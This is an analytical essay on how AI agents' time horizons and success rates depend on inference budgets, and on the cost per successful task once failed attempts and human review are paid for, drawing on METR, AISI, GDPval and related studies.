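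The way the Astra models succeeded suggests that they weren't only more efficient than Sol. Both formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. Most of the change from Sol to GPT-6 Astra therefore probably came from the model's greater reach. Rerunning Sol with several times the budget would test this. If Sol stopped making progress early in each run, more tokens would be unlikely to help, but if it was still advancing when the run ended, the budget explains more of the gap.

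The result also depends on the test conditions. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, and nobody was monitoring the network to stop an attack. Thesis9 points out that some coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range, but building a network and breaking into it are different tasks. Comparing the cost of the $168 attack with that of a human attack would require an estimate of how long a skilled person would take to carry it out.

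### From success rates to time horizons

Most of the tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used also lack human completion times. The logistic formula needs those times as *t*, so the success curves can't be converted directly into time horizons.

The size of a gain in success doesn't by itself show how much the horizon grew either. Suppose all the tasks in a benchmark took people the same time and the slope of the logistic curve stayed at 0.6, as in the earlier example. Going from 50% success to 62% would make the horizon about 1.8 times longer. Going from 85% to 97%, also 12 points, would make it about 7.5 times longer, because the last few failures are much harder to remove. The 12-point gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam could therefore mean quite different changes in horizon, even before allowing for how long the problems take people.

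The capture-the-flag tasks do have human completion times. On these tasks, AISI found that raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made one recent model's 80% horizon roughly six times longer, from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the choice of budget also affects the measured doubling time.

Similar gains are less certain for ordinary software work. Success on SWE-Bench Pro barely rose beyond 16 million tokens, but agents may need far more to finish longer projects. AISI cites MirrorCode, a benchmark where agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $3,000, and a buyer would also have to pay for failed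 runs.

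## What a success costs when failures are paid for

If a $3,000 run succeeds a quarter of the time, each success costs $12,000, because three attempts fail on average for each one that works. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, expressed this as a formula. For an agent that spends *C* on each attempt and succeeds with probability *p*, the cost per success is

$$v = \frac{C}{p}$$

The chance that the first success comes on attempt *k* is (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) × *p*, so a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. If *p* is zero, the cost is infinite.

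Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert nearly always succeeds, so the expert's cost per success is the hours worked times the wage. For each problem, they take the cheaper of the model and the expert. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for American high-school students, the average cost per problem was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and an expert available, and $2.03 with o3-mini and an expert. OpenAI charged more per token for o3-mini, but the model solved more problems, so fewer went to the expert.

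*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) divides the total spending on a set of tasks, including failed attempts, error recovery and review, by the number of successes. This average can hide tasks that the agent never solves. Suppose each run costs $10, and the agent always succeeds on five tasks and always fails on five others. The average is $20 per success, although the first five tasks cost only $10 each and the agent would not solve the others at any budget.

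For a single task, the formula holds if every attempt has the same, independent chance of success and the buyer can recognize a success at little cost. Either condition may fail on long tasks.

### Recognizing a right answer

A buyer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones doesn't know when to stop paying for more. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 128 math problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right on 82.9% of the problems with 100 answers per problem, and on 98.4% with 10,000. The paper also tested ways to pick out the right answer, such as taking the most common one or having a second model score them. With the same increase in answers, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. On the hardest problems right answers were rare, so the most common answer was usually wrong.

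Software is easier to check because a program can run tests on each attempt, but the tests are sometimes wrong. When they reject a correct solution, the buyer pays for another attempt. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming issues, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In a set of programming-contest problems, the tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

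False acceptances matter more as the agent's success rate falls. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent succeeds half the time, 95% of the answers that pass are correct. If it succeeds 3% of the time, only 38% are, because the agent produces about 32 wrong answers for each right one. Retrying therefore requires a much better checker on very hard tasks than on easy ones.

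Language models have since done better at choosing among answers, as in AISI's small pilot. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's study of professional work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare pieces of work. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so even an expert's review of such work leaves a lot of doubt about which answer is better.

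### The half-life model

To work out the cost per success on longer tasks, a buyer needs to know how quickly success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls by half with each additional time horizon, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

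$$p = 2^{-t/T}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The agent succeeds on 50% of tasks one horizon long, 25% of tasks two horizons long and about 6% of tasks four horizons long. Success would fall this way if a long task were a chain of short ones and the agent could not recover from failing any of them.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted the same kind of exponential decline to math problems that people solve by programming. This produced model rankings close to those from METR's method and horizons of similar length.

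The half-life model gives a simple limit on how long a task can be before retrying costs more than hiring a person. If the person earns *w* an hour, the task costs *wt*. If one attempt by the agent has a cost ratio of *c*, it costs *cwt*, and a success takes 2^(*t*/*T*) attempts on average. The agent is cheaper when

$$c\,w\,t\,2^{t/T} < w\,t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t < T\log_2\frac{1}{c}$$

If an attempt costs 3% of what the person would cost, the limit is 5.1 horizons. If someone also reviews each attempt, and the review costs 20% as much as having a person do the task, *c* rises to 23% and the limit drops to 2.1 horizons. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, those limits are about 137 hours and 57 hours.

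Review accounts for 87% of the cost of each attempt in this example, so cheaper tokens hardly help. Free tokens would raise the limit only from 2.1 horizons to 2.3, while halving the cost of review would raise it to 2.9. Doubling the horizon *T* helps more than either, because it doubles the limit in hours as long as *c* stays the same.

The cost ratio *c* may not stay the same, because it rises with task length if the agent rereads its whole record. If *c* is 3% for a task one horizon long and grows in proportion to length, the limit without review is 3.3 horizons instead of 5.1.

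### A failure rate that changes during the task

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that his constant failure rate was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter *k*:

$$p = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

This is the half-life model when *k* equals 1. If *k* is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail per minute as it progresses through a task. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons but much the same *k*. A Weibull curve with a low *k* gives more successes than the half-life model on tasks longer than the horizon and fewer on shorter ones.

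Applying the same cost condition to this curve gives a limit of *T* × (log₂(1/*c*))^(1/*k*). The table compares this limit with those from the half-life model and from METR's logistic curve, using the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples. Limits are in multiples of the 50% horizon.

| Curve | Limit at 3% of human cost per attempt | Limit at 23%, including review |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 5.1 | 2.1 |
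| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 56 | 4.0 |

Without review, the choice of curve changes the limit elevenfold. These limits also depend on success rates of around 3%, far from the 50% point where the data are most informative. With review, the buyer can't afford enough retries to reach that part of the curve, and the three limits are within a factor of two. The choice of curve therefore matters much less to someone who expects to pay for checking.

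The choice between the logistic and Weibull curves matters a great deal for highly reliable work. Ord notes that the logistic fits slightly better, but that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length the logistic gives. He slightly favors the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, and he regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

The curve may also be flatter because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Even if each task has its own constant failure rate, the hard ones account for most of the early failures and the easy ones for most of the successes on long tasks, which flattens the average curve. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates at different task lengths can't distinguish this explanation from a failure rate that falls during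 a task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant failure rates and varying difficulty, the fitted *k* was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's typical estimate for agents.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks of equal length differ. Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. This result depends on several assumptions, including that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

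That assumption failed when Zhao tested it with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but it got the same steps right in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. In a follow-up experiment, most of the effect on this model came from the longer lists of numbers supplied with the longer task. Asking for more steps from the same lists made little difference. These were not agent tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

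For a buyer, the cause of the flatter curve matters more than its exact shape. The limits in the table assume that every task of a given length has the same chance of success. If the curve is flatter because it mixes easy and hard tasks, retrying works well on the easy ones but wastes money on the hard ones, and the higher limits for the Weibull and logistic curves are overestimates.

### Tasks that fail every time

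There is good evidence that an agent's chance of success varies a lot between tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if it depended only on length, about 60% of METR's sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that some of this agreement could come from conditions the runs share, such as the prompt template. Either way, after one failed attempt, the next will probably fail too.

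The SWE-bench Lite results of Brown and colleagues show how much less retrying helps when some issues are harder than others. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. If every issue had the same chance of being solved, five attempts each would have solved 58%. Five attempts actually solved 29.6%, and 250 attempts solved 56%.

At 0.72 cents per attempt, the first round cost about 4.5 cents per solved issue. The next four rounds cost about 21 cents for each additional issue solved, nearly five times as much. That was still cheaper than GPT-4o, which cost 54 cents per solved issue with one attempt per issue. Retrying a cheap model can therefore be worth the money even when returns fall quickly, provided that tests check the solutions.

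When a person reviews the agent's work, it often makes sense to give up after one failure. GPT-5's results on tasks about as long as its time horizon give a rough idea of the costs. It always solved a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Suppose it solves that last group 50% of the time, and a person does any task it fails. The table shows the expected cost as a share of the cost of having the person do every task.

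| Policy | Attempt costs 3% | Attempt costs 23%, including review |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then the person | 53% | 73% |
| Two attempts, then the person | 46% | 76% |
| Four attempts, then the person | 42% | 88% |
| Retry until success, if every task had a 50% chance | 6% | 46% |

Four tries are worth paying for when each attempt costs 3%, but at 23% even a second try costs more than it saves. The simple formula in the last row underestimates the cost in both columns, by a factor of seven in the first, because most of the real cost is paying the person for the tasks the agent never solves. Using the agent still saves money in every row.

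### Review and rework in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated these costs with real professional tasks. On the 220 tasks they released publicly, an expert took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's work took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86, or 24% of the cost of doing the task, slightly more than the 20% assumed above.

Their calculation has an expert ask the model for the work, review it, and do the task personally if the result isn't good enough. With *M* for the cost of running the model, *R* for review, *H* for the expert's own work and *w* for the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's, the expected cost is

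$$E[C_1] = M + R + (1-w)H$$

If the expert lets the model try up to *n* times before taking over, it becomes

$$E[C_n] = (M+R)\,\frac{1-(1-w)^n}{w} + (1-w)^n H$$

As *n* grows, the last term disappears and the cost approaches (*M* + *R*)/*w*. This is the cost per success from Erol and colleagues, with review added to each attempt.

The table shows how many times cheaper each approach is than having the expert do the work alone. A figure below 1 means using the model costs more.

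| Model | Model's work preferred | No review or rework | One try, then the expert | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per attempt, so review made up 99% of the $87 total. A model saves money in this setup only if *w* is above 24%, the ratio of $87 to the expert's $361, and GPT-4o fell short of that. Newer models should do better than these 2025 ones, but the cost of review limits the savings. If each review still took 109 minutes, even a model whose work always passed would cost about a quarter as much as the expert.

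The figures for repeated tries are less reliable than those for one try, because they assume that every retry has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this assumption makes the models look worse than they are, since an expert can improve the instructions after a failure and gets faster at reviewing. But differences between tasks can make retrying more expensive than the figures suggest. If GPT-5 had a 68% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, its average would still be 39%, but retrying until success would cost about $498 per task, more than the expert. As long as the hard tasks don't cost more than the easy ones, the figure for a single try would stay at about $307, because it depends only on the average success rate.

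The standard for accepting work matters even more. In the calculation, the expert redoes everything that graders didn't prefer to the human version. But when other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that 29%, one try with GPT-5 would be roughly 2.4 times cheaper than the expert alone, instead of 1.18. This probably describes many employers better, because they usually accept usable work even if a human could have done it better.

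The researchers did not count the time a supervisor spends reviewing a human expert's work, but adding the same $86 review to all human work would raise GPT-5's saving only slightly, from 1.18 to 1.24 times. They also left out the harm from serious mistakes that a reviewer misses. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing work were "catastrophic", for example because the work gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud, and one such mistake could cancel out the savings from a great many tasks.

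### Checking the work in pieces

A buyer can reduce the cost of failure by dividing a long task and checking each piece before the agent starts the next. Under the half-life model, a task two horizons long takes four attempts on average. If each attempt, including review, costs 23% of what the person costs, the total is 92%. If the buyer splits the task into four equal pieces, each takes about 1.4 attempts on average, and the total drops to 33% because only the failed pieces have to be repeated. Running the pieces one after another without checks would save nothing, because a mistake in the first would still ruin the rest.

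Zhao found some support for this in the arithmetic experiment. When Qwen3-8B received the correct result of step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its failure rate in each block of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as on a short task. But arithmetic has a correct value at every step. Software with good tests comes fairly close, so splitting should help there. In a research project, though, it may take months to learn whether an early decision was right, and by then the agent has built later work on it.

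## How a growing budget changes the measured trend

An agent that takes on longer tasks spends more on each one, just as a person charges for more hours of work. Rising spending per task therefore doesn't by itself mean that agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026), written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates this kind of increase from one where the agent's spending rises as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second kind reaches a limit when the agent costs as much as the person.

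### Longer tasks and higher cost ratios

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and an agent completes one-hour tasks for $3. Its successor completes eight-hour tasks for $24. Spending per task has risen eightfold, but the cost ratio is still 3%, so developers could repeat the improvement many times without the agent costing more than a person. If the successor cost $240 per task instead, the cost ratio would be 30%, and another tenfold rise would make the agent three times as expensive as a person. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from a higher cost ratio. Such gains are hard to sustain because a company pays for inference on every task but can spread the cost of training over all its customers.

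Greenblatt illustrated this with a chart of the time horizon that each model reaches at each budget. The data are invented to show what Greenblatt expects. Both axes are logarithmic. The line for people is straight with a slope of 1, because twice the money buys twice the hours. Each model's curve starts roughly parallel to that line, then flattens as extra spending adds less. A more capable model's curve is slightly further left, because the model needs less money for the same task, and it stays straight for longer.

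A second chart plots the same invented data with the cost ratio on the horizontal axis. The straight part of each curve becomes almost vertical, because the agent does longer tasks at about the same share of human cost. A new model that mainly extends this vertical part has made progress that developers could repeat, while one that gains mainly on the right of the chart, where the agent's cost is a much larger share of a person's, has moved closer to parity.

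Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 mostly extended the vertical part. One likely exception was the work behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which developers found ways to use far more computation relative to human cost. Ord replied that METR's real curves look different. At low budgets, some rise much faster than the human line, with the horizon growing as at least the fifth power of spending, and the curves of successive OpenAI models cross. Greenblatt answered that METR made those curves by cutting long runs short, which probably understates results at low budgets, and Ord accepted this. That understatement would explain at least some of the steepness, because an agent that looks too weak at $1 will seem to improve too quickly between $1 and $5.

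### The gains from longer reasoning

Ord had already argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) that most of the recent gains came from using more compute each time a model runs. Ord compared two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 3.7 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and Ord assumed that this training started from the older model.

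Ord used data from the research group Epoch AI to plot the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and drew a line through them. The line gives the score that the newer model would get if it wrote only as many tokens as the older model. Ord credited the difference between that score and the older model's score to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
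|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition math) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition math) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Longer reasoning improved results but used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond. The time a person needs for these problems doesn't depend on which model attempts them, so at a constant price per token, the ratio of model cost to human cost rose by the same factor as token use.

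Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the gain to training. Their comparison used Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning turned off, but Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much as the older model. Ord's method corrects for this difference. Training probably also contributed to the gain from longer reasoning, since the older model might have made little use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord's split is still the useful one for buyers, who have to pay for those tokens every time they use the model.

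The evidence covers only one pair of models from one company, tested on short problems rather than agent tasks. It also reflects the change from a model that didn't reason at length to one that did, which developers could make only once. Ord wrote that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more important, but that outsiders lacked the data to isolate the effect of the extra training.

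A broader comparison gives a more mixed result. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected benchmark scores and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted the scores against time, then repeated the fit while holding the cost of running the benchmark constant:

$$\text{logit}(\text{score}) = \alpha + \beta_t\,\text{time} + \beta_p \log(\text{cost})$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success, which undoes the S-shape of the logistic curve. Among models that offered a good score for their price, holding cost constant cut yearly progress on GPQA Diamond by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 logits. The drop was only 15% on the AIME problems and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, although the software figure comes from just 13 data points. Ord's claim therefore looks much stronger for science questions than for software,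 which is closer to what METR's horizons measure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped more with software and math, without directly making each answer more expensive.

They also found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Because the questions stayed the same, the cost ratio rose just as fast. The paper doesn't compare those costs with wages, so the models may still have cost far less than human workers.

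### A simple model of horizon and budget

A short calculation shows how much the budget can change the trend. It is an illustration and not a fit to data. Let *H* be the 50% time horizon in hours, *B* the inference budget in dollars per task and *t* the date in years:

$$\log_2 H = a + g\,t + e\,\log_2 B$$

The constant *a* sets the starting level. The rate *g* is the number of times the horizon doubles each year at a fixed budget. The budget elasticity *e* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when the budget rises by 1%.

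This form is a reasonable approximation over a limited range. On its cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Near 50% success, each such gain multiplies the horizon by roughly the same factor.

With a fixed budget, the last term doesn't change and the horizon doubles *g* times a year. With a fixed cost ratio, the budget has to grow along with the horizon. If people earn *w* an hour and the cost ratio is *c*, a task one horizon long costs a person *wH*, so the agent's budget is *B* = *cwH*. Substituting this into the formula gives

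$$(1-e)\log_2 H = a + g\,t + e\,\log_2(cw)$$

If *c* and *w* are constant, the horizon doubles *g*/(1 − *e*) times a year. This is faster than *g* because a better model can do longer tasks, longer tasks justify larger budgets, and larger budgets extend the horizon again. Each round adds *e* times as much as the one before, so the total is *g*(1 + *e* + *e*² + …), which equals *g*/(1 − *e*).

If the cost ratio also doubles *k* times a year, the horizon's growth rate *G*, in doublings per year, becomes

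$$G = \frac{g + e\,k}{1-e}$$

Greenblatt suggests that in some areas where answers are easy to check, eight times as much inference might double the horizon. Eight times is three doublings, so *e* is 1/3. Suppose *g* is two doublings a year, an agent starts with a one-hour horizon and a $3 budget, and a human earns $100 an hour.

| Budget rule | Doubling time | Horizon after a year | Budget after a year | Cost ratio after a year |
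|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 6 months | 4 hours | $3 | 0.75% |
| Fixed cost ratio | 4 months | 8 hours | $24 | 3% |
| Cost ratio doubles twice a year | 3 months | 16 hours | $192 | 12% |

The models improve equally fast in every row, and only the budget rule differs. The three-month doubling time can't last, because after about two and a half years an agent would cost as much as a person. If buyers then refused to pay more for an agent than for a person, the horizon would double every four months. Raising the ratio of agent cost to human cost from 3% to 100% lengthens the horizon only once, by a factor of (1/0.03)^(*e*/(1 − *e*)), or about 5.8.

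Ord expects such a limit. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Ord predicted that growing inference use would strain both companies' capacity to serve models and customers' ability to pay, and that developers would partly return to improving the first stage of training. Another participant objected that a task twice as long might be worth more than twice as much. That could justify a larger budget for work that no person is available to do, or that an agent can finish much sooner. But if a person could do the work equally well and in time, its value gives a buyer no reason to pay the agent more than the person.

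### Fixed token limits and unlimited budgets

An evaluator who fixes the token limit measures something close to *g*, although an employer would usually spend more on a longer task. Suppose three successive models can do tasks that take a person up to 4, 8 and 16 hours, and each costs $3 per hour of human work replaced, or 3% of the human cost. With a limit of $24 per task, their measured horizons would be 4, 8 and 8 hours, because a 16-hour task needs $48. Progress would seem to have stopped, even though the newest model can do longer tasks and still costs far less than a person.

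AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a small example from real tests. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take a person more than eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model also always solved the sixth.

For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found that the time horizon grew about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents …* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time at 2.5 million tokens covered a longer period and left out the two strongest models, so it isn't directly comparable.

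A fixed token limit also becomes a smaller dollar limit when tokens get cheaper. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token budget can grow through higher spending, more efficient inference or better hardware. If the price per token halves *p* times a year, a fixed dollar budget adds *ep* to the growth rate measured at a fixed token limit. For example, if that rate is two doublings a year, *e* is 1/3 and token prices halve once a year, this adjustment shortens the doubling time at a fixed cost ratio from 4 months to about 3.4. For the newest models, the adjustment can lengthen the doubling time instead, because they sometimes cost more per token than the models they replace.

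METR's plateau rule has the opposite problem, because it lets the budget grow until more spending stops helping the model, regardless of what a person would cost. If each new model reaches its plateau at about the same ratio of model cost to human cost, the measured trend is also the affordable trend, but if that ratio rises with each model, the measured trend includes progress that can't continue at the same pace once the model costs as much as a person.

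The horizon trend alone isn't enough to tell which of these is happening. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings a year. If *e* is 1/3, a *g* of 2.2 and a steady cost ratio would produce that trend, and it could continue as long as the models kept improving. A *g* of only 1 would produce the same trend if the cost ratio were rising about 13-fold a year. A cost ratio that started at 3% would then reach parity in less than a year and a half, after which the affordable horizon would double only every eight months. Analysts of METR's data disagree about whether the cost ratio has risen.

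Falling prices provide a partial check on such numbers. The budget needed to reach a given horizon halves *g*/*e* times a year. In the worked example, that is six halvings, or a 64-fold fall. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of five- to tenfold. Those estimates come mostly from math and science benchmarks, with some from games and software, so they don't rule out a faster fall for long agent tasks. But they suggest that *g* is lower or *e* higher than in the example. With *g* at 2, a 13-fold fall would imply an *e* of about 0.54.

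### How much the elasticity varies

Published horizons at different budgets imply higher elasticities for cybersecurity than the example's 1/3. The elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which the horizon grows, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the budget grows. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in tests by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, which gives an elasticity of about 0.76.

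| Test | Budget | Horizon | Implied *e* | 1/(1 − *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model | 20 times larger | 6 times longer | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| AISI, best models | 20 times larger | 7 times longer | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 times larger | 3.4 times longer | 0.76 | 4.1 |

The last column shows how many times faster the horizon would grow with a fixed cost ratio than with a fixed budget. These multipliers differ widely even though the elasticities are fairly close, so a small error in *e* changes the multiplier a lot. AISI's higher figures are also uncertain because its tests had few long tasks.

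The elasticity is probably much lower for METR's older software tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens, and AISI warns that its results may not hold for all software work. On a plateau, *e* is near zero, so all three budget rules give almost the same trend. But the next model's plateau may begin at a higher budget.

Newer models also seem to have higher elasticities. In the simple model, a twentyfold larger budget multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, so the trends at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens should be parallel on a logarithmic chart. But AISI's trend is steeper at 50 million. To explain the difference in slope, *e* would have to rise by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 a year, which would soon take it past 1.

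Even for a single model, *e* changes along the curve, so relying on one value can be badly misleading. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* marks two points on METR's curves. At the "sweet spot", *e* has fallen to 1 and the agent's cost per hour of human work is at its lowest. At the "saturation point", *e* has fallen to 0.1, a somewhat arbitrary threshold, and 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. The formula divides by zero at the sweet spot, while at saturation it gives a horizon that grows only 1.1 times as fast under a fixed cost ratio as under a fixed budget.

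*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar decline on open-ended tasks, using Elo ratings, which rank competitors by their results against one another. Agents gained a lot from their first tokens but less from later ones, until one long run did worse than independent attempts with the same total number of tokens. Human contestants kept improving, and their gains grew faster than their effort. The point at which an agent slowed down was a useful guide to when to start a new session, so part of the decline probably comes from continuing a run for too long.

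The formula also fails as *e* approaches 1. At 0.9, a six-month doubling time with a fixed budget becomes 18 days with a fixed cost ratio, and at 1 the growth rate is infinite. When *e* is 1, doubling the budget doubles the horizon, so a buyer who can afford the agent for short tasks can also afford it for longer ones, up to the point where the curve bends. The horizon then depends on where that bend is, which a constant *e* doesn't capture. A better calculation would use the whole curve to find the longest horizon the agent reaches at the chosen cost ratio.

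How fast token needs grow with task length is a separate question from how much a larger budget extends the horizon. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, the tokens GPT-5.4 used per success grew as the 0.64 power of the time fast human solvers took, so harder problems had lower cost ratios. That fit includes only problems the model solved at least half the time. AISI's fitted power of 0.7 to 1 for agent tasks also suggests that the cost ratio doesn't rise with length. But AISI's round examples, millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week, suggest that it does, because a 40-hour week is only 40 times as long as an hour while billions are about a thousand times as many as millions.

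### Data that would identify *e* and *k*

To estimate *e*, an evaluator would run the same model at several budgets on tasks with reliable human times, telling the model each budget in advance. The budgets should include the cost ratios that employers might accept. They should also cover the full cost of the work, as METR recommends in its July note, including any experiments the agent runs. METR treats elasticity as a natural summary when returns follow a power law, but notes that there may be no consistent relationship to summarize.

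Comparing different models at different budgets works much less well, because newer models tend to be both better and more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that holding cost constant halved the rate of progress in their larger sample but made no difference among record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, for which they had only seven data points. With so few points, and with time and cost rising together, the fit can't reliably separate their effects.

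Estimating *k* requires each model's cost ratio on tasks near its own horizon, at the prices at the time of its release. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested testing whether inference costs double faster than the horizon does. In the model, *k* is the difference between those two growth rates. If spending per task doubles every three months and the horizon every four, *k* is 4 − 3, or one doubling a year. The test should count only the spending needed to reach the horizon, since tokens used long after performance has plateaued would inflate the result.

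METR publishes its raw run data and analysis code, so outsiders can estimate cost ratios for many of the models on its chart. The same data are less useful for estimating *e*, because METR didn't run the agents separately at smaller budgets.

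## Whether frontier agents are becoming dearer relative to people

Two analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from METR's run data. In December 2025, Ord found moderate evidence that the best agents were getting more expensive per hour of human work replaced, and that some already cost about as much as people. The second analyst, replying in 2026 with more of METR's data, put the cost at about 3% of a person's and found no sign of a rise. Much of the gap arises because they define the cost of an agent's work differently.

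### Ord's hourly cost

Ord's measure is the cost of a task at the limit of the agent's ability, divided by the length of that task. If *x* is the most an agent may spend on any one task and *H*(*x*) is its 50% time horizon under that limit, the hourly cost is

$$r(x) = \frac{x}{H(x)}$$

The hours are the time a person would take to do the task. An agent that reaches a two-hour horizon with a $20 limit therefore costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes the task in 15 minutes.

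Hardly anyone who extended METR's trend was asking about this hourly cost, and the people Ord asked made very different assumptions about it. Some assumed the total cost of a task stayed the same as tasks got longer, which would mean the hourly cost was falling exponentially. Others assumed the total cost was growing exponentially, as task length was. Over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold, while efficiency gains had offset an unknown part of that growth.

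METR's total spending is a poor guide to this rate, so Ord used the GPT-5 chart that METR made by cutting long runs short.

He first drew lines of constant hourly cost. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log *H* = log *x* − log *r*, so on a chart with logarithmic axes each hourly rate is a straight line with a slope of 1. Lower rates lie further to the left. The curve for people also has a slope of about 1.

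For each model, the line that just touches its curve marks the sweet spot, where the hourly cost is lowest.

METR's headline horizons lie much further along the curve, closer to the saturation point, where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. Some curves jump at the end, which makes the saturation point harder to locate.

| Worker | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
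|---|---|---|
| Person | $120 | about the same |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the saturation point |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

In total dollars, GPT-5 needed a limit of about $10 to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach two hours. Reaching a horizon 2.7 times as long therefore took 25 times the spending, an elasticity of horizon to spending of about 0.3. The limit for o3 at its full horizon was $525, and o3 would still fail half of the tasks of that length.

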